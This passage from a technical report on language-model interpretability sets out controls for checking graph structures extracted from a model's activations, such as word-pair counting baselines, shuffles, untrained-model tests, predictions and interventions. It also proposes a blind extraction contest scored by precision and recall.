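The easiest check is to see how much of the graph can be recovered from the text alone by counting which words appear next to each other. After 200 words of the grid walk, Park and colleagues' plot of the activations still showed little order. By then the walk has crossed each of the 24 links about eight times on average, so a list of adjacent words would already be complete or nearly so. Counting also works on the ring prompts, where some adjacent words are not linked. In a ring of ten words, each linked pair appears side by side about six times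 as often as any unlinked pair. An extraction method that needs a language model to find these graphs does worse than simple counting.

Shuffling the prompt helps distinguish what the model learned during the walk from what it learned in training. If a ring of weekdays can still be extracted after the words are randomly reordered, the ring comes from training. A more demanding shuffle would keep the number of times each word follows each other word and scramble everything else. On the ordinary word grid, this only produces another random walk on the same grid. Such a walk contains no information about the graph beyond its pairs of consecutive words, so no control of this kind can distinguish a model that has learned only the pairs from one that has learned the graph. If two nodes were both called "door", however, the shuffle would remove the information that distinguishes them, and an extraction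 that still found two doors would have to be wrong.

Applying the same method to an untrained model with random weights tests whether the architecture and decoder can produce the grid without training. If the method recovers the grid, the decoder is probably assembling the graph from traces of the words in the activations. If it fails, the graph depends on something the trained model does. But training also produces the attention heads that copy the previous word, so this control doesn't rule out blending.

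Testing competing graphs helps catch a graph that is nearly right but still passes a permutation test. The analyst can compare the best graph with versions in which two words are swapped, and with other kinds of graph that have the same number of links. A more complicated graph will often fit better because it has more links to adjust, so the comparison should use activations that weren't used to choose the graph. More than one graph may also fit. When the weekdays were rearranged, the activations contained both the calendar order and the new ring.

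Predicting what the model does next is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on a true graph. The analyst uses some prompts to extract a structure, then uses that structure to predict the model's answers to other prompts. The test is useful when the structure and a plain count of word pairs give different predictions. The model's mistakes are especially informative. If the extracted graph wrongly puts "milk" next to "math", and the model also gives "math" a high probability after "milk", the extraction has probably found something about the model, not just the text.

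Interventions add evidence about whether the extracted graph reflects what causes the model's answers. An analyst could edit the activations based on the graph and predict which answers will change. Edits of the same size based on a competing graph would be a fair control. The main difficulty, which earlier experiments also encountered, is that changing a word's place can also change which word the model takes it to be. A failed edit is inconclusive, because the model may keep another copy of the same information elsewhere.

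### A blind test

These checks could form part of a contest in which one team hides the structure and another tries to recover it. The design below is this report's own suggestion, not an established protocol, though it would satisfy Guest and Martin's criterion.

The first team would choose various kinds of graphs, including rings, grids, trees, clusters and irregular graphs. It would place words on them at random, generate the prompts and deposit the answers with an outside party. Some prompts would contain the same words in random order, to test whether a method reports structure where there is none. The recovery team would develop its method on practice graphs and fix every choice, including the layer, before running it on the real prompts. For each prompt, it would return a list of nodes and links or state that it had found no structure. A third team would do the same using only the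 text of the prompts, not the model.

The score should depend on the links. It can't be the share of all pairs classified correctly, because a 4-by-4 grid links only 24 of its 120 pairs and a team that reported no links at all would score 80%. Two numbers avoid this:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct links reported}}{\text{all links reported}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct links reported}}{\text{all true links}}.$$

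A team that guessed 24 links at random would get about five right and score 20% on both measures. The grid with "milk" and "sand" exchanged, which easily passed the permutation test, would score 75%. Small graphs can be included if there are enough of them, because a team has a one in three chance of guessing a single ring of four correctly but only a one in 243 chance of guessing five such rings.

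Graphs in which every node has its own name would be useful only for practice, since the team with the text could solve them by counting word pairs. The real test should use several aliased words, each standing for more than one node, because counting can still score well when only one word is repeated. In the grid with two doors, for example, counting produces a single door. If the scorer matches it to the door with four true neighbours, only the other door's three links are wrong, so counting scores 88% on both measures. If eight words each stood for two of the sixteen nodes, counting would produce only eight nodes and could match at most 10 of the 24 links.

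Hidden nodes have no names, so the scorer would try every way of matching the two recovered copies of each word to the two true ones and keep the best result. Eight such words give only 256 combinations. The first team would also have to confirm that the text contains enough information to determine the graph, because no one should be penalised for missing structure that the text doesn't determine. George and colleagues' model, for example, recovered only part of a room's layout when it saw the colours without the movements. Running that model on the prompts would give a better text-only baseline than counting.

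A perfect score would not prove that an extraction is right about the model, because the sealed answer describes what generated the text, which may differ from what the model encoded. Suppose the model treats the two doors as one place and predicts all seven neighbours after every "door". An extraction that correctly reported one door would then lose points, while one that reported two would match the sealed answer despite being wrong about the model.

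The contest should therefore have a second score for how well each team's graph predicts the model's probabilities on new walks and the effects of particular edits to the model's activations. If the graph from the activations predicted these better than the graph from the text, especially where the model made mistakes, the recovery team would have learned something about the model that it could not have learned from the prompt.
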